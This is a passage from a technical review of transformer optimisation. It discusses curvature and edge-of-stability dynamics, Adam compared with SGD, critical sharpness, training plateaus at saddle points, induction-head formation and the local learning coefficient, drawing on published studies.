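Rescaling also explains how one optimiser can struggle where another succeeds. In the two-weight example, gradient descent and Adam each run without momentum at half their largest stable learning rate, and Adam's divisors are held constant. Gradient descent reaches the minimum along the steep direction in one step but needs about 23,000 steps to cover 90% of the distance along the flat direction. Adam reaches the minimum along the flat direction in one step and covers 90% of the distance along the steep direction in about 22.

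In *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need (to Understand Transformer Optimization)*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) compared SGD with momentum and Adam on small transformers without softmax or feed-forward layers. In the basic version of the task, the input contains 20 example pairs (x, y) generated by a random linear rule, and a three-layer network has to predict y for a new x. They picked the best of ten learning rates for each optimiser and repeated the runs with six random seeds. Adam did better in all three versions of the task, and its lead grew as the number of layers increased from two to eight.

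Both optimisers minimised the same function, so a plot of the loss around the same starting weights would be identical for both. The plot alone can't show that a transformer is hard to train, because that also depends on the optimiser.

Ahn and colleagues also measured the ratio of the largest curvature to the median curvature along each path. After 750 steps, it was between 1.8 and 9.6 times as high on the SGD path as on the Adam path, though the 9.6 figure varied widely between seeds. By then the two optimisers had reached different places on the landscape, so the comparison shows the curvature where each one went but doesn't establish that curvature caused Adam's lead over SGD. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, since Ahn and colleagues cite experiments on full transformers in which Adam kept its lead when every step used all the data.

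### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Curvature at the start of training is a limited guide because it changes during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks by plain gradient descent on the full dataset and found that curvature usually rises. In the stage they call progressive sharpening, the sharpness grows while it is below 2/η. In the stage they call the edge of stability, it hovers at or just above 2/η, while the loss fluctuates over short periods but falls over longer ones.

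One network was trained to classify 5,000 small photographs with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the sharpness limit is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time. The loss spiked about 215 steps later. The quadratic approximation predicts divergence at this point, but the loss came back down and training continued.

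In another run, reducing the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000 made the sharpness immediately start rising again, until it reached the new limit of 300. So the learning rate had been holding the sharpness down. The pattern also appeared in a transformer trained on a small set of Wikipedia text.

When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues simulated gradient descent with infinitely small steps on VGG-19, an image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 at the start to a peak of 2,227.6. A constant learning rate would have to be below 0.0009 to stay stable throughout, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, training took 329 steps.

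These numbers weaken the case for judging training difficulty by the starting curvature. The initial sharpness of 6.3 didn't predict the later rise by a factor of 350. A region that is too sharp for the learning rate also isn't necessarily a problem, because the network trained about 50 times faster at the limit than below it.

Nobody has a full explanation for progressive sharpening. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) analyses why training doesn't diverge at the edge of stability, but it assumes the sharpening and leaves its cause open. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found less sharpening in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. With small random batches, the sharpness settles at lower values that no formula reliably predicts.

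Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with Adam in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*. In full-batch training, the preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there across several architectures and learning rates. This is strong evidence that the derivation with constant divisors describes real Adam well.

The raw sharpness, however, often kept rising. At a small learning rate, the following cycle repeated:

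1. The preconditioned sharpness crosses the limit, and the weights start to oscillate.
2. The oscillation produces large gradients.
3. Large gradients increase Adam's divisors, which lowers the preconditioned sharpness.
4. Training becomes stable again, and the raw sharpness continues to grow.

Adam can train in regions that are too steep for gradient descent, so a plot of such a region would wrongly suggest that training was going badly. At larger learning rates, the weights moved to a flatter region instead.

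Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues also trained two translation transformers with a warm-up of 40,000 steps. As the learning rate rose to 0.001, the limit on preconditioned sharpness fell to 38,000. With large batches, the preconditioned sharpness fell with it, much as Gilmer and colleagues had seen for SGD. The Post-LN version failed late in the warm-up, when its loss and preconditioned sharpness both spiked.

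### Testing the next update directly

Critical sharpness avoids second derivatives altogether. Kalra and colleagues take the update direction Δθ that the optimiser has already computed and look for the critical learning rate, η_c, which is the smallest learning rate at which a step along it would raise the loss. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c. The search works as follows:

1. Compute the loss at θ − ηΔθ for an initial guess η, usually the previous measurement.
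2. If the loss is below its current value, double η until the loss is above it. If it is above, halve η until it is below. Either way, η_c now lies between two values that differ by a factor of two.
3. Test the midpoint and keep the half that contains η_c. Repeat until the two ends are within about 6% of each other.
4. Take the average of the two ends as η_c.

Suppose the true value is 0.0013 and the guess is 0.001. The loss falls at 0.001 and rises at 0.002. Testing the midpoints 0.0015, 0.00125, 0.001375 and 0.0013125 narrows the range to between 0.00125 and 0.0013125. This gives an estimate of 0.00128 after six evaluations of the loss. Kalra and colleagues typically need five or six evaluations, none of which requires backpropagation.

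This is a one-dimensional slice of the landscape, like the plots in earlier sections, but it follows the direction in which the weights are about to move, and its horizontal axis is the learning rate. η_c is the learning rate at which the curve climbs back to its starting height.

For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the gradient's squared component along each eigenvector. It is therefore at most the ordinary sharpness, and can be far lower. In a landscape with curvatures of 1,000 and 1, where the steep direction accounts for 1% of the gradient's squared length, critical sharpness is about 11, which suggests that any learning rate up to 0.18 is safe. A step at 0.01 lowers the loss, but it also multiplies the displacement in the steep direction by −9. That raises critical sharpness to about 456 and lowers the safe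 limit to 0.0044, so a second step at 0.01 raises the loss.

Kalra and colleagues saw a similar delay in a small image classifier trained on its full dataset. Ordinary sharpness climbed steadily, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the limit. With smaller batches, both rose gradually. In a transformer with about 100 million weights, critical sharpness followed the preconditioned sharpness throughout training. The method can therefore monitor training with little computation, but a low value doesn't guarantee that the next hundred steps are safe.

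### Seven billion weights

Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, using published checkpoints from the whole of training. Critical sharpness fell rapidly early on, then rose through the rest of the model's 4-trillion-token pre-training and a further 50 billion tokens on a more selective mix of data. They describe this as the first evidence of progressive sharpening at a practical scale.

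The learning rate may account for much of the rise. After 2,000 steps of warm-up, it declined towards a tenth of its peak, and in the second stage it fell to zero. The limit is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the limit rose throughout this decline, and sharpness at the edge of stability would rise with it. The checkpoints can't show what would have happened at a constant rate. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) also reports that sharpness tends to increase while the learning rate falls, in both a language model and an image network.

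Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than those in the original training. They didn't have Adam's saved averages, so they rebuilt them over 100 steps with the weights held fixed. They then averaged the measurement over the next 100 steps. These approximations could shift the absolute values, but they are unlikely to have created a trend across the whole run.

The same search can help choose a data mixture before a run starts. Kalra and colleagues computed updates from mixtures of mathematics and general web text, and measured how far each update could go before the loss on other data rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the safe step for web text was about ten times smaller than for the other tasks. The safe steps for the different tasks were equal when web text made up about 70% of the mixture. In fine-tuning runs, about 60% web text gave a good balance between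 improving at mathematics and keeping general knowledge. The slice was useful here because it followed real updates and was used for a narrow question about step size.

### Depth and curvature

Ramasinghe and colleagues tracked curvature while training transformers with 8, 16 and 32 layers, which had 640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. All three runs used a peak learning rate of 0.008. The 8-layer model trained smoothly. In the two deeper models, both raw and preconditioned sharpness surged during warm-up, and training diverged.

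A surge in curvature at the moment of divergence doesn't by itself show that the curvature caused the divergence, since diverging weights can also move into regions of higher curvature. Theory helps only partly, because Ramasinghe and colleagues derive only an upper bound on curvature. The bound grows with depth, but they acknowledge that residual connections and normalisation can keep the actual curvature well below it. The learning rate was also 20 times the 0.0004 that they use as a standard setting for this kind of model, so the result doesn't mean that 16-layer models are unstable in normal training.

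They then tried to control curvature by adding depth gradually. The model trains at half depth until the learning rate reaches its peak, and the remaining layers then join in four groups, 500 steps apart. Until a layer joins, all its weights except the normalisation weights are zero, so it passes its input on unchanged.

At the high learning rate, this method was the most stable of those tested on 16-layer models. On one web dataset, it reached a perplexity of 25.0, while the best alternative, which normalises queries and keys, reached 49.9 and the unmodified model diverged. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. In a longer run of 25 billion tokens, the gap between the two methods was smaller, at 18.4 against 20.3. At the standard learning rate, gradual depth without learning-rate warm-up did about as well as the usual warm-up.

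The method as described has the same problem as the two-weight network at a = b = 0, where the slope is zero. A transformer layer whose weights are all zero also has zero gradient. The gradient for its output matrix is proportional to the signal from the earlier matrices, and the gradient for those matrices is proportional to the output matrix. Both the signal and the output matrix are zero, so Adam would never move any of the weights.

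Unless the code differs from the description, the added layers would have stayed idle, and the results would be those of a network with half the depth. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that adding all the layers at once worked about as well as adding them in groups. They attribute this to the new layers growing gradually from zero, but idle layers would give the same result. Measuring the weights of the added layers, or training a permanently half-depth model for comparison, would show whether the added layers had trained. Setting only the output matrices to zero would avoid the problem, but Ramasinghe and colleagues rejected that version because they expected curvature to rise suddenly when the layers joined.

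### Does the landscape flatten or sharpen?

Zhou and colleagues present the early flattening of their language models as contrary to progressive sharpening. The studies differ in what they measured, when, and at what learning rate:

| Study | Optimiser | Measure | Learning rate | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Kaur and colleagues | Gradient descent, full dataset | Raw sharpness | Constant | Sometimes a brief dip, then a rise to 2/η |
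| Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues | Adam, full dataset | Preconditioned sharpness | Constant | Rise to 38/η, then level |
| Zhou and colleagues | AdamW | Raw sharpness | Constant after 16 steps | Jump after the first update, then a steep fall |
| Alimisis and colleagues | SGD | Estimate from changes in the gradient | Constant | Fall, then rise |
| Kalra and colleagues, OLMo-2 | AdamW | Critical sharpness | Warm-up, then decay | Fall, then rise |

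Part of the conflict is about timing, because curvature can fall and then rise within one run. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues also noticed early dips, and both Alimisis and colleagues and Kalra and colleagues saw a fall followed by a rise. Zhou and colleagues' eigenvalue curves cover the early steps, when curvature may still be falling.

Preconditioning probably explains more of the difference. Kalra and colleagues also trained a transformer of about 100 million weights at a constant learning rate, and its preconditioned sharpness rose until it reached the limit. Zhou and colleagues trained a 93-million-weight model, and its raw sharpness fell. These are the two most comparable runs. Both used AdamW and text from the same collection, but their batch sizes, momentum settings and warm-ups differed.

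The two trends are compatible if the gradients shrink. At the edge of stability, the preconditioned curvature is about 38/η, so in the simple case without interactions between weights

raw curvature ≈ (38/η) × typical gradient size

If the learning rate stays constant and the typical gradient falls to a tenth of its size, the raw curvature has to fall to a tenth as well. This fits what Ramasinghe and colleagues found in a 1-billion-weight model, where the gradients shrank relative to the start, the preconditioned sharpness settled into a narrow band, and the raw sharpness ended up lower. In the small networks of Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, by contrast, the oscillations kept the gradients large, and the raw sharpness rose.

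The learning rate schedule also matters, because warm-up pushes sharpness down and decay makes room for it to grow.

If this account is right, the raw landscape can flatten while Adam's limit gets tighter. Zhou and colleagues' explanation of warm-up would then hold only if the preconditioned sharpness also fell, which they didn't measure. Tracking raw and preconditioned sharpness through one run, first at a constant learning rate and then during decay, would test this directly.

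## Flat starts: why some runs sit on a plateau

A learning rate that is too high can keep the loss flat, as it did in the runs with very short warm-ups. But many plateaus occur at learning rates well below the stability limit, in regions where the loss barely changes in any plotted direction. Some runs leave such a region a thousand times faster than others, and plots of the region usually look the same for fast and slow runs.

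### A worked example

Consider a network that multiplies its r weights together and should output 1, with the loss

L = ½(1 − w₁w₂…wᵣ)²

With r = 2, this is half the loss of the two-weight network from earlier sections. If every weight starts at 0.01, the product is 0.0001 for r = 2 and 0.00000001 for r = 4, so both networks start with a loss of almost exactly 0.5. A filter-normalised slice from −1 to 1 moves each weight by at most 0.01, so the loss stays between 0.4996 and 0.5 for r = 2, and between 0.4999998 and 0.5 for r = 4. Both curves look flat on an axis from 0 to 0.5.

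Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, takes very different times to leave the two regions. The weights start equal and stay equal, and their common value w changes at the speed

dw/dt = (1 − wʳ) wʳ⁻¹

While w is small, the first factor is about 1, so the speed is about wʳ⁻¹. For r = 2, w grows in proportion to itself and takes about ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 time units to get from 0.01 to near 1. For r = 4, the speed is about w³, and the same growth takes about 1/(2 × 0.01²) = 5,000 units. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 46 steps for r = 2 and 50,000 for r = 4.

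| Number of weights | Size of the slope for each weight | Most negative curvature | Time until the product reaches ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | none | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −1 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | −0.02 | 99 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | −0.0003 | 5,000 |

With four weights, doubling from 0.01 to 0.02 takes 3,750 units of time, or three quarters of the plateau. The loss is still 0.49 after 4,995 units, and five units later it is below 0.05. The learning curve looks flat and then drops suddenly, although the weights grew the whole time.

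Curvature separates r = 2 from the larger networks, but it is less useful for comparing those with each other. At the saddle point, where all the weights are zero, every second derivative is zero for any r of 3 or more. So the Hessian is the same for r = 3 and r = 4, although the plateaus near the saddle point differ in length by a factor of 50.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that a similar rule holds for deep fully connected networks with smooth activations. The time to leave the plateau depends on r, the number of layers whose weights start small, at scale ε, while the other layers start at normal size. This time is roughly constant for r = 1, proportional to ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and proportional to 1/εʳ⁻² for larger r. Halving ε therefore makes the plateau four times as long when r = 4, but adds only a small fixed amount when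 r = 2. The total depth affects only the constant factor.

They tested the rule for r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted the constant at one starting scale and used it to predict the escape times at the other scales. The predictions agreed closely with the measured times. The theory covers gradient flow on a squared loss, in networks without attention or residual connections.

Attention has a similar multiplicative structure, because its output depends on the product of the query and key matrices. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention models whose weights start very small, at a scale of ε. Two of the other weight matrices grow quickly, in a time proportional to ln(1/ε). The query and key matrices stay tiny during this stage, because the gradient of the loss with respect to them is zero to first order when the weights are near zero.

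### What Adam does on a plateau

Adam divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a small gradient alone need not stall training. If every step moves each weight by a learning rate of 0.001, the four-weight network takes about 830 steps to raise w from 0.01 to 0.84, where the product reaches ½. The two-weight network only has to reach 0.71, which takes about 700 steps, so the thousandfold difference between the networks almost disappears.

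Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, support this with theory for simplified networks whose weights multiply one another entry by entry. They used sign gradient flow, which moves every weight at the same speed, as a stand-in for Adam. It moved away from a saddle point faster than ordinary gradient flow, including in deeper networks. In their experiments, SGD with a small learning rate stayed stuck near a saddle point that Adam escaped.

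Adam can still be slow on a plateau. It adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. In the example with six weights, each gradient is 10⁻¹⁰, so the constant makes up most of the divisor and Adam's steps are only about 1% of the learning rate. Noise can also slow progress. If a weight's gradient averages 10⁻⁶ but varies by 10⁻³ from batch to batch, Adam divides by about 10⁻³. The systematic part of each step is then about a thousandth of the learning rate, and the rest is random.

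Adam also rescales each weight's update separately, so it can't correct for a narrow valley that runs diagonally across the weights. Suppose a loss has a curvature of 100 when two weights grow together and 0.01 when one grows as the other shrinks. The curvature along either weight alone is about 50, and the two weights' gradients are nearly the same size. Adam divides both by nearly the same number, so the curvature remains 10,000 times larger in one direction than in the other.

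*Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* examines this case by measuring the ratio of largest to smallest curvature in small networks that learn to reproduce an image. Where Adam stalled, the ratio was still between 100,000 and a million after Adam's rescaling. Momentum can at best reduce the effect to the square root of that ratio, about 300 to 1,000. Where the steep directions lined up with individual weights, the rescaling reduced the ratio by factors of 16 to 887, and Adam did about as well as methods that use second derivatives, provided it met no saddle points.

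### Inside a transformer on a plateau

Gopalani and Hu examined the internals of their one-layer transformer during its plateau on the addition task from the first section. The network produces one output for each of 16 random input numbers, and the correct first output is a copy of the first input. They trained it with Adam on 256 new sequences at every step, so it couldn't lower its loss by memorising.

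During the plateau, the network had already learned to copy the first number, and it mostly repeated itself on the rest. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs identical to the next one rose to about 0.8. The internal vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction), which Gopalani and Hu call representation collapse. Neither pattern was present at the random starting weights, so a plot centred there could not have shown them.

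They attribute much of the delay to attention. To solve the task, each output has to attend to the one or two inputs it depends on. The share of attention on those inputs rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and a noticeable part of the rise happened while the loss was still flat.

Two interventions support the explanation:

- Multiplying the attention on the correct inputs by 10 from the start made the loss converge faster and kept the similarity below about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau longer.
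- They fixed the embeddings and the query and key matrices at their final values from a finished run, and retrained the other weights from random values. Training took much less time and showed no significant plateau. Fixing the feed-forward layer or only the embeddings in the same way did not help.

These experiments show that attention is the bottleneck, but Gopalani and Hu leave open why it learns slowly. Their network has no softmax, so the output of its attention layer contains a product of four weight matrices, like the example with r = 4. Such a product can have small slopes near the start of training, but Adam would largely remove their effect. Part of the plateau may just be the time that the weights need to move far enough. At their learning rate of 0.0001, Adam can move a weight by only about 0.01 in 100 steps, which is half the size of a typical starting weight of 0.02.

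The plateau also depends on the task. When every output had to repeat the first input, the same kind of network trained without a noticeable plateau. The two runs can start from identical weights, so the difference must come from the data.

Representation collapse also occurs in larger models. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 science questions to early checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and compared the internal vectors for eight generated tokens. The average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many of Pythia's early answers were one token repeated. In OLMo-2 7B, the average similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These results don't show that the collapse delays training in large models.

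### Plateaus at solutions with short contexts

Some plateaus begin at a partial solution that uses too little of the context. Suppose that "ab" is always followed by c and "eb" by d, and that the token before b is a half of the time and e the other half. A model that uses only b does best by giving c and d a probability of ½ each. Its loss is ln 2, while a perfect model would reach zero.

The gradient at this solution can still be zero. After "ab" the training signal pushes the probability of c up, and after "eb" it pushes it down by the same amount. Any weight whose effect depends only on b receives both pushes, and they cancel. To use the earlier token, the network needs an attention head to fetch it and a later layer to read the head's output. If the head outputs zero and the later layer gives that output zero weight, changing either alone has no effect. This is the same kind of saddle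 point as a = b = 0 in the two-weight network.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* proves a general version of this result for a simplified two-layer transformer. Each training sequence follows its own random rule for how the next token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens, and the model has to infer that rule by counting within the sequence. As the sequences and the scale of the attention weights grow, the gradient shrinks towards zero at solutions that count using too few previous tokens.

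In the first section's experiment, where the next token depends on the previous two, the model's attention changed from one such solution to the next. The experiment used five tokens and sequences of 32, and ran Adam for 16,384 steps. At first both heads in the first layer attended equally to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau both attended to the previous token. The loss dropped for the last time when one head shifted its attention to the token before that.

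The theorem explains why training slows down at these points, but not how long the slowdown lasts. That depends on the curvature, the noise, the optimiser and how close the weights come to the saddle point. The second plateau lies some distance from the starting weights, so a plot around the start wouldn't include it.

### A landscape in two meaningful variables

The best case for landscape pictures of transformers comes from *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026). They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from random ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the training data included enough different chains, the model first learned to predict the next state from how often each state had appeared. After a long plateau, it abruptly switched to predicting from what had followed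 earlier appearances of the current state.

The switch requires an induction head, a circuit that spans two attention layers. The first layer records at each position which state came just before it. The second layer attends to positions whose recorded state matches the current one and copies the states at those positions. Gibson and colleagues describe the circuit with two numbers. δ is how strongly the first layer attends to the preceding position, and β is how strongly the second layer favours matching positions.

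They plotted the loss over β and δ, and at each point they used the best values for the weights that combine the network's paths. The surface has a shallow, nearly flat region around β = δ = 0, where the model predicts from frequencies. Around β = δ = 1, the loss drops steeply into a second basin, where the induction head works. These features match the plateau, sudden drop and low final loss on the learning curve.

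The analysis also explains why training leaves the plateau in the right direction. In a rough calculation, the first term that matters near the origin is the product βδ, so the loss would fall equally whether both numbers grew or both became negative, as in the two-weight network. A more careful calculation gives two small slopes that favour positive values. For example, the next state in a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to repeat the state before the current one, so attending to the preceding position helps a little from the start. With ten states and sequences of length 256, the slope along δ is about 0.0001.

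Gibson and colleagues tested two predictions:

1. Replacing the second-to-last state with a random draw removes the direct slope along δ. β should still grow in proportion to time, but δ should grow in proportion to time squared, because only β now pulls it along. The measurements matched.
2. The length of the plateau should grow in proportion to N/ln N, where N is the length of the sequences. It did so both in the reduced model and in a two-layer transformer without its first feed-forward layer, trained with SGD. Going from 256 to 1,024 states should lengthen the plateau by a factor of about 3.2.

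A random slice through the same network could not have supported such predictions, because raising β or δ takes a coordinated change to many weights and a random direction contains almost none of that change. The cliff appears only when both β and δ have grown, and a slope of 0.0001 would be too small to see next to the average curvature. A plot in β and δ shows the loss along the directions in which the weights move.

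Deriving the plot took a lot of work. Gibson and colleagues first identified the circuit in trained transformers by disabling connections one at a time. They then reduced the model to eight numbers, plus the weights that encode relative position, by removing the feed-forward layers and using the fact that all ten states are interchangeable. They trained the reduced model, saw that nearly all parameters except β and δ stayed at zero, and calculated the slopes by averaging over all possible chains. Words in natural text are not interchangeable, so an ordinary language model can't be simplified in the same way. They also needed successful runs to find the circuit, so they drew the plot only after seeing the outcome it explains.

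The plot's predictions stop holding with more complex optimisers and position encodings. The plot also assumes an unlimited supply of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them instead of forming an induction head. Near that number, the outcome depended on the random seed, and some networks had not formed an induction head after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues then slowed down learning in the first layer's attention to the preceding position, without changing what the network computes, and the threshold roughly doubled. Between the two thresholds, the same loss landscape therefore led to an induction head under the original training rule and to memorisation under the slowed one.

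In *Loss landscape visualization 1*, Liu (2026) proposes an easier way to choose useful axes. At each step of a finished run, he takes the direction in which the weights are moving and the direction in which that movement is changing, and computes the loss on the plane they span. He then blends the planes into one surface. The method needs no knowledge of the task, but the axes have no meaning of their own. So far he has applied it only to small networks that fit curves such as x² and sin x, and has left the interpretation of their plateaus to later posts.

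### Progress that the loss does not show

Sparse parity produces a plateau almost by design. The input is a list of n bits, each −1 or 1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network isn't told which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of three bits. A network that has found two of the three correct bits still predicts no better than chance, because the third is equally likely to be −1 or 1.

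Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained several kinds of network on this task. The networks stayed at chance for a long time and then learned abruptly. The gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits from the beginning, and training gradually amplifies the difference while the loss and the error rate stay level. Barak and colleagues therefore argue that SGD does not find the right bits by wandering at random.

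In the product example, three weights that start at 0.01 have all doubled after 50 time units, halfway through the plateau, but the loss has fallen by only 0.000007. Measuring the weights would reveal steady progress, but someone who watched only the loss might stop the run.

### The local learning coefficient

The Hessian at a minimum can't distinguish a direction in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically from one in which it doesn't rise at all. The local learning coefficient can, because it depends on the volume of the low-loss region around the minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby region where the loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. A lower λ means that more of the nearby region has almost the same loss as the minimum.

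The table gives examples for a network with two weights.

| Loss near the minimum | Hessian eigenvalues | V(ε) is proportional to | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 and 2 | ε | 1 |
| w₁² | 2 and 0 | ε^(1/2) | ½ |
| w₁⁴ | 0 and 0 | ε^(1/4) | ¼ |
| constant | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two losses have the same Hessian but different coefficients.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient at checkpoints throughout training. In their method, the weights take a random walk near a checkpoint, with a bias towards low loss and a pull back towards the starting point. If the average loss hardly rises, many nearby settings of the weights have similarly low loss, and the estimate is low. The paper criticises random slices because they mostly show the directions in which the loss curves and miss those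 that leave it unchanged.

They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and no feed-forward layers, and divided its training into five stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing. The model learned which token tends to follow which in the first stage and common longer phrases in the second. It formed attention heads that look at the previous token in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. A transformer with about 50,000 weights, trained to fit linear rules from examples in its input, went through a similar sequence. It first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and then specialised in the kind of data it was trained on. Statistics based on the Hessian did not show clear boundaries between these stages.

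Most of the stages matched changes that Hoogland and colleagues could identify inside the models, and other random seeds gave similar divisions. This is good evidence that the coefficient tracks real changes in what a transformer computes, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to train. The coefficient is defined only at a minimum, and most checkpoints are not minima, so the estimates depend on a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint. We also can't tell from a low coefficient whether the loss has a slope. Hoogland and colleagues did not test whether the coefficient can predict how long a run will stay on a plateau.

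### Two landscapes with the same start

Even when training leaves the flat region quickly, the region itself may not indicate which way the better solution lies. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training*, construct two landscapes to show this. Most of their paper treats the layers of a transformer as a continuous flow, but the construction needs only one layer, two possible tokens, one training example and one adjustable number, a. The two networks differ only in how a sets a bias in the layer. With simple values for the constants, the score of the correct token exceeds the other token's score by

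s(a) = 5 − (a² − 1)² − 0.1a in the first network

s(a) = 5 − (a² − 1)² + 0.1a in the second

and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)). Both networks have one basin near a = −1 and one near a = 1. The left basin is better in the first network, and the right basin is better in the second.

Suppose both networks start at a = 0.5. Their losses are 0.0124 and 0.0112, and both fall as a increases. Gradient descent takes both networks to near a = 1, which is the worse basin for the first network. Huan and Yuan conclude that no rule for choosing the starting weights from the input data alone can guarantee fast convergence to the better basin, because such a rule would choose the same a for both networks.

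At a = 0 the two networks have the same loss, but their losses fall in opposite directions, each towards that network's better basin. Any start between about −0.025 and 0.025 would therefore work for both networks, but slowly, because it lies on top of the hill between the basins, where the slope at a = 0 is only about a tenth of the slope at 0.5. Ending in the wrong basin also gives only a modestly higher loss, 0.0074 instead of 0.0061, because the construction requires the two basins to be almost equally deep.
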